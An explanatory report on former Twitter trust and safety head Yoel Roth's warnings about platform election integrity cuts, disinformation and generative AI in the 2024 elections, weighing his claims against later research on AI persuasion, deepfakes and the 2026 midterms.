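# Yoel Roth on AI, disinformation and election integrity in the 2024 elections

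## Who Yoel Roth is and how platforms protect elections

Yoel Roth is a specialist in trust and safety, the part of an online company that writes and enforces rules against harmful content and conduct. He worked at Twitter (now X) for nearly eight years and ran its trust and safety department until he resigned in November 2022. Over the next fourteen months, he became a prominent critic of how social media companies were preparing for the 2024 elections. In *Concerns Mount Over Social Media and 2024 Elections*, Miller (2023) counted at least 65 national elections in more than 50 countries for 2024.

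His subject was election integrity work, the part of trust and safety that protects elections from voter suppression, false claims about voting and covert manipulation. Platforms built most of it after Russia interfered in the 2016 US election. Roth argued that they were now giving it up, and that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) was adding to dangers elections already faced.

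### Roth's career and his statements

Roth was studying dating apps for a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania when he took an internship at Twitter in 2014, and he returned full time the next year. In *Social Media and the 2024 Elections* (2024), a Swarthmore College talk to fellow graduates, he recalled that the first item in his first moderation queue was a six-second video of a dog on fire. It looped until he pressed a button marked "ban", though nobody had told him what the standard was.

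After the 2016 election, Roth led the team that uncovered the Russian campaign on Twitter. Accounts with names such as "Pamela Moore" and "Crystal Johnson" posed as Americans from Wisconsin and New York, but their phone numbers traced back to St Petersburg. In his written testimony to Congress, *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, Roth (2023) described the people behind them as agents of a foreign government whose mission was to stoke culture-war disputes. He said his team went on to expose and ban hundreds of thousands of such accounts from Russia, Iran, China and elsewhere.

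Roth became a public figure in May 2020, when Twitter first put a fact-checking label on one of Donald Trump's tweets. The tweet claimed that California's plan to mail ballots to all eligible voters would enable fraud. Roth later told a fact-checkers' conference that he had applied the label himself (Poynter, 2023). Between election day and 6 January 2021, Twitter acted on more than 140 other posts from Trump's account. Roth wanted to ban the account on the day of the Capitol riot, but colleagues overruled him, and Twitter banned it two days later.

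Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, and Roth left about two weeks later. After the takeover, Roth had tweeted that safety had improved by some measures. When an interviewer asked at the end of November whether he still thought so, he answered "No", according to Reuters' *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022). He then held fellowships at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. In March 2024 he took charge of trust and safety at Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, according to Silicon Republic's *Former Twitter staffer Yoel Roth joins dating app giant Match* (2024).

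Most of what he said about the 2024 elections therefore predates both that job and the elections themselves. The main statements are these:

- 8 February 2023: written testimony to the Oversight Committee of the House of Representatives, on how Twitter made and enforced its rules.
- 30 June 2023: the conversation at the fact-checkers' conference in Seoul.
- September 2023: a New York Times essay, *Trump Attacked Me. Then Musk Did. It Wasn't an Accident*, on personal attacks as a way of putting pressure on platforms.
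- 26 September 2023: a panel at the UCLA School of Law, on the resources platforms would have in 2024.
- Autumn 2023, about 13 months before the American vote: an interview with the journalist Thor Benson for the newsletter Public Notice, *Yoel Roth on Elon Musk gutting Twitter's election integrity team*.
- 20 December 2023: a podcast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year of AI and Elections* (2023), where he spoke among other things of data voids, subjects on which people search for information and find little that is reliable.
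- 24 January 2024: the Swarthmore talk, where his chief worry about AI was the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once the public knows that fakes are common.

He continued to speak about the elections while at Match Group, for instance on the Hammer Museum's September 2024 panel *Democracy and Risks to the 2024 Elections* (2024).

### Actors, behaviour and content

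When Benson asked him how best to deal with election disinformation, Roth borrowed his answer from Camille François, who researches online influence campaigns. Disinformation here means false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive; misinformation is the broader term and doesn't require that intent. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) splits the problem into three layers because different people have to detect each one and each needs different remedies.

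Actors are the people behind a campaign. The ones who matter here know what they are doing and hide who they are. The methods for finding them grew out of cybersecurity. Investigators look for traces such as the St Petersburg phone numbers, link accounts to a known group, shut them down and watch for the group to return under a new identity. Governments can help, since intelligence agencies often have information about foreign operatives that companies lack. François also noted that, as of 2019, no major platform's terms of service explicitly prohibited governments from running covert influence campaigns on it.

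Behaviour covers the techniques that let a few people pass for many, such as automated accounts, paid engagement and troll farms, where paid staff run fake personas. In elections, this usually means coordinated manipulation, where groups of accounts, often fake, act together while hiding who runs them. As with spam, analysts look for patterns across accounts and can largely ignore what any single post says. Responses range from showing the posts to fewer people to suspending the accounts. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and said it did so because they used fake accounts, not because of what they posted. This approach lets a company act without deciding what is true. It may still catch people who joined in innocently, and François thought that removing political accounts during a campaign called for far more outside scrutiny than spam filtering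 gets.

Content is the layer every user can see, and François suggested that this is probably why lawmakers concentrate on it. A platform can label a post, attach a fact-check, or remove it. Roth added the prebunk, a correction people see before they encounter the false claim.

A hoax from 2014 shows that the layers can take different lengths of time to establish. On 11 September that year, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic chemical leak in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, with false images and a link to a dedicated website. Officials could establish fairly soon that the content was false because there was no leak. Later, it was discovered that the accounts had worked together to imitate a spontaneous local panic. Identifying the actor, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, took a few more years, by which time an election would have been long over.

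François mentioned platforms' recommendation systems only as something that deceptive behaviour can exploit. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* later proposed making distribution a separate layer. Roth kept to the original three layers and put most weight on the first two. He told Benson that nobody would defend the free-speech rights of fake Russian accounts. That is surely right, but fake accounts are the easier part of the problem. Trump posted under his own name, and with speakers like him a platform has to judge what they say.

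### Which falsehoods Twitter acted on

Roth told Benson that people lie about candidates' positions all the time and that Twitter never policed such lies as misinformation; voters and candidates should argue them out. As an example of what Twitter's rules did prohibit, he imagined a post claiming that immigration officers would be patrolling outside a polling place in Maricopa County, Arizona. Claims of that kind are known to keep eligible voters at home, and most states outlaw them. On this view, whether a falsehood interferes with voting matters much more than how false it is or how unfair it is to a candidate.

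A real case came from India, where officials mark voters' fingers with ink. Roth said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that posts on Twitter claimed the ink contained pig's blood, apparently to keep Muslims from voting. Twitter attached fact-checks and removed a number of the posts. The label on Trump's tweet fits the same principle because the tweet was about mailing ballots, but it fits less clearly because whether postal voting invites fraud was also a political dispute. Distinguishing the voting process from political argument does not help much when politicians are arguing about the process itself.

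On 4 February 2020, Twitter announced a rule on synthetic and manipulated media. Roth, then its head of site integrity, signed the announcement with the product manager Ashita Achuthan and explained the rule to reporters. The announcement does not list the rule's drafters, so his role in writing it is unclear. Roth and Achuthan described a public consultation that drew more than 6,500 responses. Nearly nine in ten respondents found warning labels on significantly altered media acceptable, but only 55 percent of those in the United States found it acceptable to remove all such media.

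The rule followed that preference. Moderators were to apply three tests:

1. Has someone significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated the media? Roth told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2020), that the change had to affect the meaning.
2. Does the person sharing it do so deceptively, for example by presenting it as a record of real events?
3. Is it likely to affect public safety or cause serious harm? The listed harms included voter suppression and intimidation.

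Altered media could get a label, a warning to anyone about to share it, reduced visibility or a link to an explanation. Removal was reserved for material likely to cause harm. Labelling began on 5 March 2020.

The test case at the time was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that someone had slowed down to make her seem drunk. It was a cheap fake, which is misleading media made without AI. A deepfake is media made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Roth said that Twitter would label the video and leave it up, according to Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020). Under Facebook's new policy, as Fortune (2020) explained, the company would remove misleading media only if it was made with AI and leave the rest to its fact-checkers. Twitter's rule applied regardless of the editing tool, so the company didn't have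 to rewrite it when generative AI arrived.

This seems inconsistent with Roth's later remark that Twitter left lies about candidates alone, because the Pelosi video was a falsehood about a politician and had nothing to do with how people vote. Perhaps the difference is that people can rebut a false claim, whereas doctored footage looks like evidence. Roth does not draw that distinction in the interview, but his two positions are hard to reconcile without something like it.

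### The arithmetic of scale

Companies like to point out that harmful posts are a minute share of the total. In the Swarthmore talk Roth granted the point and did the sum. Suppose that 0.001 percent of tweets are harmful, one in every 100,000. Twitter carried about 500 million tweets a day, so

500,000,000 × 0.00001 = 5,000 harmful tweets a day,

or 150,000 a month. The percentage was hypothetical, but Twitter's enforcement record makes it look modest. In the second half of 2021, by the figures in Roth's testimony, the company took down nearly 600,000 accounts over child sexual exploitation, another 100,000 or more that advertised illegal goods and services, and some 33,000 that promoted terrorism or violent extremism. That comes to roughly 4,000 accounts a day before anyone has looked at an election.

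The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the 5,000 harmful tweets. If a detection system wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless tweets, it would raise about 500,000 false alarms a day, or a hundred for every harmful tweet, and people would have to sort through them. Twitter employed thousands of people to do such work, many through contractors. Roth's organisation, which wrote the policies and ran the investigations, had about 220 people. Election claims are also slow to sort. For example, a reviewer who knows nothing about Indian voting ink will not understand the purpose of a post about pig's blood.

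### The New York Post decision

The decision that Roth himself describes as a mistake concerned a single newspaper story, so volume played no part in it. Senior staff handled it, and they had a written rule to follow.

The rule was a response to 2016, when Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic side and leaked them through social media accounts and WikiLeaks, and no platform intervened. Roth told the Seoul conference that, according to most studies, if any Russian effort changed votes that year, it was this one. After the leaks, he wrote Twitter's policy on hacked material, under which Twitter would remove material if it came from a hack and someone was leaking it on Twitter.

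On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published a story based on files from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. The paper got the files through a computer repairman and Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani, and some security experts suspected another hack and leak. Twitter made the Post delete several tweets and blocked links to the story across the service. About 24 hours later it acknowledged the error, then changed the policy.

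Roth has consistently said that he opposed the block, but his accounts of what he proposed instead differ. In February 2023 he testified that he had recommended a milder step, stopping Twitter's algorithms from recommending the story while staff tried to learn more. In June, according to Poynter, he said he had recommended taking no action, because the evidence of a hack was too weak. He may have meant no action under the hacked-materials policy, which would reconcile the two accounts. According to his testimony, Twitter did not take the milder step because the policy, which Roth had written, did not provide for it. The manipulated-media rule, from the same year as the block, would have given staff more options because it included a range of labels and warnings.

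In François's terms, Twitter suspected a hostile actor, could not establish that there was one, and acted against content anyway. Roth said this was because the company "wanted to avoid repeating the mistakes of 2016". He declined to claim that Twitter had been proved right, since nobody had an obvious answer to a suspected but unconfirmed foreign attack on an election.

The politicians who questioned him disagreed about how much harm the mistake had done. At the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Protecting Speech from Government Interference and Social Media Bias, Part I* (2023), the Republican chairman, James Comer, said that the Post did not get its account back for two weeks. He also argued that FBI warnings had primed the companies to suppress the story, as had a rehearsal of a Hunter Biden leak the month before, in which one of the witnesses took part. Jamie Raskin,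 the senior Democrat, said that a private company had made an editorial decision about links to one article, which readers could find elsewhere throughout. Raskin has the stronger legal argument, since the First Amendment restrains governments and leaves a company free to choose what it carries. But Comer's point about the two weeks fairly corrects any account in which the damage ended after a day, and those two weeks fell within the last three weeks of a presidential campaign.

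## Why Roth said platforms were less prepared for 2024

Twitter had a full staff and a written policy when it made its mistake over the New York Post story. Roth's complaint about 2024 was that companies were getting rid of both. In a talk at Swarthmore College on 24 January 2024, he said that platforms were less prepared than they had been for any election since 2016. Miller reported a narrower claim from the UCLA panel in September 2023, where Roth worried that platforms would have fewer resources in 2024 than in 2018 or 2022. That claim should be easy to check against the number of people each company employs on elections, but few companies publish that number.

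Roth's explanation was mostly political. Public anger after 2016 pushed companies to pay for election teams. Then people who saw those teams as censors pressured the companies, which found it safer to moderate less. They cut staff and settled for weaker measures, and Twitter also closed off the data that outsiders would have needed to see the effects.

### How public pressure changed sides

Roth told the Swarthmore College audience that platforms really don't like it when people yell at them, and that campaigns aimed at advertisers, such as Stop Hate for Profit, had helped him get more money for his staff. On the UCLA panel, he blamed the cuts on an easing of that pressure. Musk fired people "because we took our foot off the gas", he said, according to a transcript by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that regards Roth's profession as a censorship industry.

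In a New York Times essay of September 2023, which Portside reprinted, Roth described the pressure he faced after Twitter labelled Trump's tweet about postal voting in May 2020. The next morning, the White House adviser Kellyanne Conway named him in public. A day later the New York Post filled its cover with old tweets in which he had mocked Trump and other Republicans. Trump called him a "hater", and months of threats followed. Roth thought the attacks were meant to make the next moderation decision harder, whether or not anyone proved bias. He called this working the refs, a phrase he borrowed from Rich Bond, a former Republican Party chairman.

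As evidence that the attacks succeeded, Roth wrote that Twitter encouraged its staff to look for solutions within the rules that would spare the company hearings and angry press. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene broke the rules at least five times before Twitter banned one of her accounts in 2022. This suggests the attacks may have made Twitter more lenient, but nobody can say how it would have treated her without them.

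His Indian examples are stronger because they show both the threats and how Twitter responded. In 2021 police visited two Twitter offices after the company fact-checked a politician from the ruling party, and executives then required top-level approval for any sensitive decision about India. When Roth's team wanted to expose a propaganda campaign run by a branch of the Indian military, lawyers warned that local employees could face sedition charges, which carry the death penalty. Twitter waited more than a year, then disclosed the campaign without naming the government.

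The attacks on Roth grew worse after he resigned. In December 2022 Musk gave internal documents, the "Twitter Files", to writers he had chosen. The early releases included the names of junior employees, and one employee in the Philippines was severely harassed. Musk also used a paragraph from Roth's dissertation to suggest falsely that Roth condoned paedophilia. Roth and his husband sold their home and moved.

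Researchers outside the companies faced subpoenas, lawsuits and demands for records. Roth explained at Swarthmore College that a records request can stop research even if no one wins a case. A professor who is asked for every email containing the word "election" has to read and redact each one to protect students' privacy, which leaves no time for research. Miller noted that Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had reported a rise in hateful posts on X, and that some universities were dismantling their programmes. But Kate Starbird's centre at the University of Washington, she said, still had dozens of researchers at work.

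### What the companies cut

Roth himself gave the first public figures on the cuts, and he meant them to reassure. In early November 2022, while he still worked for Musk, he tweeted that layoffs had reached about 15 percent of trust and safety, compared with about 50 percent of the company, and that front-line moderators were least affected. Engadget's *Twitter’s Head of Safety says election integrity is ‘top priority’* (2022) reported cuts that the 15 percent figure did not include. Twitter had abolished its curation team, which countered misinformation but was outside Roth's department, and had dismissed many engineers who worked on safety.

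Roth resigned days later. By January 2024 he estimated that more than 80 percent of Twitter's former staff had gone. In September 2023, press reports said that X had cut its election team by half after promising to expand it. Musk replied that the team had been "undermining election integrity" and that "they're gone", according to *US Election Platform Preparedness* (Frances-Wright, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. Roth told Benson that X had eliminated the whole team, including one person he had hired early on who had recently been supporting major elections alone. Musk's reply fits Roth's account better than it fits the press reports that X had cut half the team.

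The advocacy group Free Press (2023) counted 17 policies against hate and disinformation that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had withdrawn. The same day, a Free Press witness told Canadian parliamentarians that the companies had laid off about 40,000 people in a year, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. That number covers all types of jobs, so it does not show how many safety staff, let alone election staff, were lost.

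Money is the obvious alternative to Roth's explanation. Musk said in November 2022 that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day, and Roth's own essay mentions general cost-cutting. Political pressure hardly explains such large layoffs. It is a better explanation for the withdrawn policies, because a company short of money can keep a rule and enforce it less.

Roth's favourite example of a weakened measure was Facebook's labelling in 2020. Facebook did not fact-check politicians, but people were demanding labels, so it added ones that directed readers to its election information centre without calling the post false. The company could then tell regulators that it labelled misinformation. The labels illustrate a hollow measure but are poor evidence of decline, since they date from 2020, when by Roth's account platforms were better prepared. Later changes support his claim of decline more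 directly. X switched off the feature that let American users report election disinformation and began to accept political advertising, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*.

Twitter had also been the easiest large platform to monitor. Researchers and journalists could collect public posts in real time for free until Musk began charging more than most of them could pay. Roth suspected this was deliberate. According to Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025), X also published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and it reportedly took down earlier ones back to 2011.

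### One rumour and seventy elections

The missing staff would have handled claims like the Indian rumour that there was pig's blood in voting ink. Before a platform can choose between a fact-check and removal, staff have to recognise the rumour as voter suppression, establish that it is false, find the same claim in other languages, and check whether the accounts spreading it are working together.

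Roth asked listeners to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast to multiply that work by hundreds or thousands of claims, and then by 70 elections. He gave no figure for the time each claim takes. If it is two hours, and a specialist works 1,750 hours a year, then

100 claims × 70 elections × 2 hours = 14,000 hours, or 8 specialists for a year;

1,000 claims × 70 elections × 2 hours = 140,000 hours, or 80 specialists for a year.

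Eighty people is not many for a company the size of Meta, but it is far more than X could provide if one person had been handling its major elections. The estimate also understates the staff needed, because an expert on the ink used in Indian elections can't replace an expert on Mexican politics, and false claims tend to cluster in the days before a vote. On the other hand, Roth described the 70 elections as concurrent, but they were spread over a year, so a team could move from one to the next.

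Roth did not think software would fill the gap. In autumn 2023 he told Benson that no company had built technology that could fact-check elections. By January 2024 he was more tentative, saying that AI seemed to match human moderators in some situations but that there was little evidence that it did so in languages other than English. Later progress in AI has dated this part of his argument more than any other.

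When the podcast's host asked whether American elections were better protected than others, Roth said they would probably be the best protected, because the companies are mostly in California and the regulators and advertisers they fear focus mostly on the United States. Platforms would assign their limited staff there, leaving voters in India, Taiwan, Southeast Asia and Latin America with less support, even though he thought the threats in those places might well be greater.

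Roth seems to have underrated Europe's safeguards. Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the European Commission issued election guidelines and ran stress tests with the platforms. The United States had no power to do either, as Frances-Wright and colleagues pointed out. X maintained a searchable advertising library for the EU but not for the United States. EU elections also have a rapid response system through which outside monitors flag posts to Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft, although the companies take part voluntarily and need not act on the flags, according to the Irish research institute FuJo. Formal arrangements can also lead to little action. TikTok, for example, admitted to fact-checking only 15 pieces of content in six months across the EU countries where it had coverage. None of this helped voters in India, so Roth's larger point about unequal protection stands.

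### Retreat or correction

On 27 September 2023, the day of the reports about X's election team, X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, appeared at the Code Conference in California shortly after Roth. Axios' *Yaccarino defends X over hate speech rise accusations* summarised her defence that advertisers were returning, that the company would soon be profitable, and that critics should acknowledge its progress on antisemitism. None of these points concerned elections. Roth had told the same conference that things were worse "by any measure" except Twitter's own. He was overreaching too, because he also said that outsiders could no longer measure what happened on the platform.

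X had a better argument in Community Notes, which lets volunteers add context to posts. X told Frances-Wright and colleagues that the program's membership had grown from 100,000 to 600,000 in under a year. They welcomed the growth but noted complaints that notes arrived late or contained errors. Yaccarino conceded at a Senate hearing that X needed more moderators.

Katie Harbath, who used to direct Meta's policy on elections worldwide, was on the UCLA panel with Roth and shared much of his worry, but she objected to treating the matter as all or nothing. She said people were still doing the work with what they had, and TikTok, Discord and Twitch were building new tools. Miller reported that she advised people to "panic responsibly". Her advice is probably a better guide than Roth's superlative, which lumps together companies that were behaving differently.

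Some of the people who put pressure on the platforms also say that it worked, which supports Roth's explanation. Michael Benz, a former State Department official who runs the Foundation for Freedom Online, accepts nearly all of Roth's causal account. He agrees that hearings, lawsuits and the Twitter Files made the companies retreat, and he is glad they did. He thinks fear of Russian interference was a pretext for controlling what Americans said. In NewsBusters' *Big Tech Methods Change — BUT Secondhand Effects of Censorship Remain*, the Media Research Center, a conservative monitoring group, also takes some credit for the retreat of X and Meta.

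Benz's best evidence is a set of emails about Hamilton 68, a dashboard that claimed to track Russian influence. Roth complained inside Twitter that it was labelling genuine conservative accounts as Russian, and said those people deserved to know. Twitter never told them. The episode shows that some people did misuse the Russian label, but also that Roth objected, which fits poorly with the picture of him as an eager censor.

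The larger dispute is over whether the government directed the platforms' decisions. At Swarthmore College, Roth summarised the accusation that the Department of Homeland Security, which could not lawfully censor posts, passed its wishes to researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington, who passed them to the platforms, which obeyed. Roth replied that no such arrangement existed. He said that platforms often disagreed with the government, that he was frequently the one disagreeing, and that each company reviewed outside reports itself.

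Roth is a good but hardly neutral witness to what Twitter did with such reports, and a poorer witness to what officials said to Stanford. He denies that Twitter took researchers' reports as orders, though not that researchers sent them. He does not defend everything officials did, and told Benson that White House emails berating Facebook's staff over covid posts looked "pretty scary". Benz points to researchers boasting that they had pressed platforms into stricter rules before the 2020 election. Those boasts are evidence of lobbying, but the claim of a pipeline needs evidence that the government directed it.

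### How the platforms stood in 2024

Roth had said that YouTube, Facebook and TikTok had all laid off trust and safety employees. Seven weeks before the US election, Frances-Wright and colleagues looked specifically at election teams, and their findings were more mixed.

| Platform | Election staff | Fact-checking | Reports on covert networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Reportedly halved in 2023 | No outside partners; Community Notes | Stopped in 2022 |
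| Meta | Reported cuts after the 2022 midterms | More than 90 outside organisations | Quarterly |
| YouTube | No cuts | Automated matching and outside fact-checkers | Quarterly, with updates between |
| TikTok | No cuts | 17 outside organisations | Monthly from May 2024 |
| Snapchat | No cuts | In-house team | None |

So Roth's warning holds for X and probably for Meta. It is doubtful for the other three platforms, at least on election staffing, and TikTok also began publishing monthly reports that year. The evidence is hard to interpret even for Meta. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* lists New York Times reporting that the company had no election "war room" in 2024, whereas the ISD researchers described election operations centres with staff from several departments but could not tell how much time those staff spent on elections.

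Campaign groups were harsher. Free Press (2024) judged the online landscape worse than in earlier election cycles. It reported that none of the companies it approached agreed to add safety staff, and it gave failing grades to X, Discord, Rumble and Twitch because they sent no substantive reply. The grades measure what companies promised, so they don't show how many voters encountered a false claim.

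Nobody outside the companies can supply that figure. To test whether smaller teams did harm, a researcher would need to know how many people saw false claims about voting in 2020 and 2024, and how fast each platform acted in each year. X charged more for its data than most researchers could afford, and the other platforms gave only partial access. Meta reported on covert networks so late that its findings for October and November 2024 were not due until about February 2025. Without this data, the companies' defenders cannot show that the cuts did no damage either.

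Roth's explanation that companies gave way to pressure does not quite cover X. Musk owned the company and thought the old election team had been the threat. In October 2024 he opened an "Election Integrity Community" on the platform, and false claims of voter fraud spread, according to Pitt Cyber.

### From Meta's reversal to the 2026 midterms

In January 2025 Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported that many observers saw this as an attempt to appease the incoming Trump administration. If they were right, it is a clearer example of Roth's mechanism than anything from 2023, because Meta was not cutting half its workforce at the time. In September 2025 YouTube moved to readmit creators it had banned.

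CCDH later reported that abuse and threats against American lawmakers on Meta's platforms had risen fourfold. But Meta had also begun recommending more political content, and the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. If the number of abusive comments rose fourfold, the share of comments that were abusive rose by a little under 60 percent. That is still a large increase, though it concerns abuse, not false claims about voting.

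By the November 2026 midterms, it had become normal for platforms to rely on volunteers and software. ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) found that platforms had scaled back outside fact-checking and their trust and safety teams. ISD acknowledged that volunteers and software can work at greater scale, but called dependence on them in a fast-moving election "untested". In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) also reported that major platforms had reduced their moderation capacity.

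Some enforcement continued. Instagram removed "Emily Hart", an AI-made conservative influencer reportedly run by a medical student in India, for fraudulent activity, but only after the persona had drawn millions of views. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found 32 false claims about the midterms appearing 432 times across 12 platforms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). That is an average of 13.5 appearances per claim, but the count doesn't measure how many people saw them.

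Democrats in Congress took up the complaint. In October 2026, two weeks before his own election, Senator Mark Warner said that 25 technology companies had "hugely failed" to remove or label AI election fakes as promised (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). An August letter to Meta from Representative Kevin Mullin and 18 colleagues was more useful. It asked for Meta's American election staffing and budgets in 2020, 2024 and 2026 (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers slam Meta’s election safeguards*). The 2020 and 2024 figures would help to test Roth's January 2024 claim for one company, though not his earlier comparison with 2018 and 2022.

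Mullin's group could not compel an answer. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and from 3 January 2027 they will control its subpoena power. Roth had counted subpoenas among the causes of the retreat. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, keep a running list of the inquiries lawmakers have said they will pursue, with a category for platforms, privacy and elections.

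## How far Roth thought AI threatened the 2024 elections

Roth thought AI added to the work of election teams that were already too small. In December 2023, he told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that everyone had spent the year learning to panic about AI's long-term possibilities, such as a superintelligent system that could conquer humanity. He said he worried about that too, but with three billion people about to vote, he wanted more focus on "the grounded realities of how AI can disrupt elections".

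Later in the conversation Roth sounded less patient. He spoke of "long-termist, alarmist concerns" and of loud voices in Silicon Valley that talked about whatever served their companies. This is in some tension with his earlier remark, but both are about priorities, and he didn't call superintelligence impossible in either.

Roth was worried about the elections but openly unsure how much AI would affect them. He saw AI as arriving on top of foreign disinformation, extremism and the erosion of democratic institutions, "chronic illnesses" that nobody had cured. He said nobody yet knew whether AI would do more than a "human baseline" to change what voters believe and do, which is much more cautious than predicting that AI would swing elections. Yet he also called the mix of fakes and staff cuts "a recipe for disaster", a claim that is harder to defend than his doubts. Some of his specific warnings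 have since held up better than others.

### Persuasion and reach

Roth cited research from the Stanford Internet Observatory as evidence that AI could persuade people. He said that in certain circumstances and "with appropriate tuning", AI propaganda had convinced people more effectively than human propaganda. He did not name the paper, but his description fits *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, which appeared in a journal two months after the podcast.

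The researchers took six articles that journalists or other researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three new articles on each subject. They prompted it with a sentence or two giving the original's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. In December 2021, they asked 8,221 American adults how far they agreed with six claims, including one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Each person judged four of the claims without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two and judged those.

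| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Edited prompt, best of three articles on each subject | 52.7% |

Roth's summary is accurate, because AI beat the human writers only in the last row. The "tuning" was a person rewriting the prompt and keeping the best articles. The comparison in that row is also biased toward AI, because the researchers chose the best articles by their scores in the same survey, while the human propagandists had one article per subject. Without help, GPT-3 did slightly worse than the propagandists.

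Roth then said the study suggested that AI might realise an old fear about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy accused of swaying voters in 2016 with messages tailored to their personal data. The study does not support this conclusion, because Goldstein and colleagues did not tailor their articles to individual readers. The articles also worked about equally well across parties and social groups, which gives a propagandist little reason to tailor them. Argyle et al. (2025) tested messages customised by AI and found no evidence that they were much more persuasive than a single generic message. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of research on AI and elections, add that tailoring requires accurate data on each voter, and that AI does not make it cheaper to deliver the message to that voter.

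His question about the human baseline took longer to answer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found insufficient evidence of any overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI was clearly more persuasive in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

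AI also outperformed professional canvassers, including at their own job of soliciting donations. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

AI seems to have won by sheer volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. More worryingly for elections, inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

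This answers Roth's question for text conversations, though mostly with models released after the 2024 elections. It does not show that AI can sway an electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk for a median of 14 minutes. When they contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

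Other experiments come closer to campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements among 19,145 people. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute chat moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. Suppose, generously, that this meant four changed votes in every hundred conversations, and that one voter in a hundred talked to a campaign's chatbot:

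0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, or four votes in every 10,000.

That would decide only a very close election, and fewer of the changes would last until polling day. The main difficulty is getting more people to talk to chatbots. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) counted the cost of both reaching and convincing voters, and judged ordinary campaign methods much easier to scale. Voters may also resist AI outreach. In survey experiments reported in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Americans and Britons found such outreach less acceptable when it aimed to persuade, and the British were less willing to take part in it.

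Repeating a message doesn't guarantee results either. Simon and Altay cite a field experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. Those were conventional advertisements, and a chatbot might do better, but a campaign in 2024 would still have had to get voters to open the chat.

### The Biden robocall

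In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. Speaking at Swarthmore College that month, Roth called the fake "troubling" and described voice imitation as one of the scarier developments in AI. He added that people were still detecting and debunking such fakes quickly, though he thought later ones might be more convincing.

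The call was an attempt to suppress votes with the kind of falsehood Roth had always thought platforms should act on. But it went out by telephone, so even a fully staffed election team at Twitter could not have stopped it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls, fined the person responsible $6 million under rules that apply whether or not a call uses AI.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message about as easily. They also doubt that it worked, since listeners had to believe that the president was personally calling to ask them to stay at home. They are probably right about this call, but a cloned voice giving a false polling date in the name of a county clerk would be much easier to believe.

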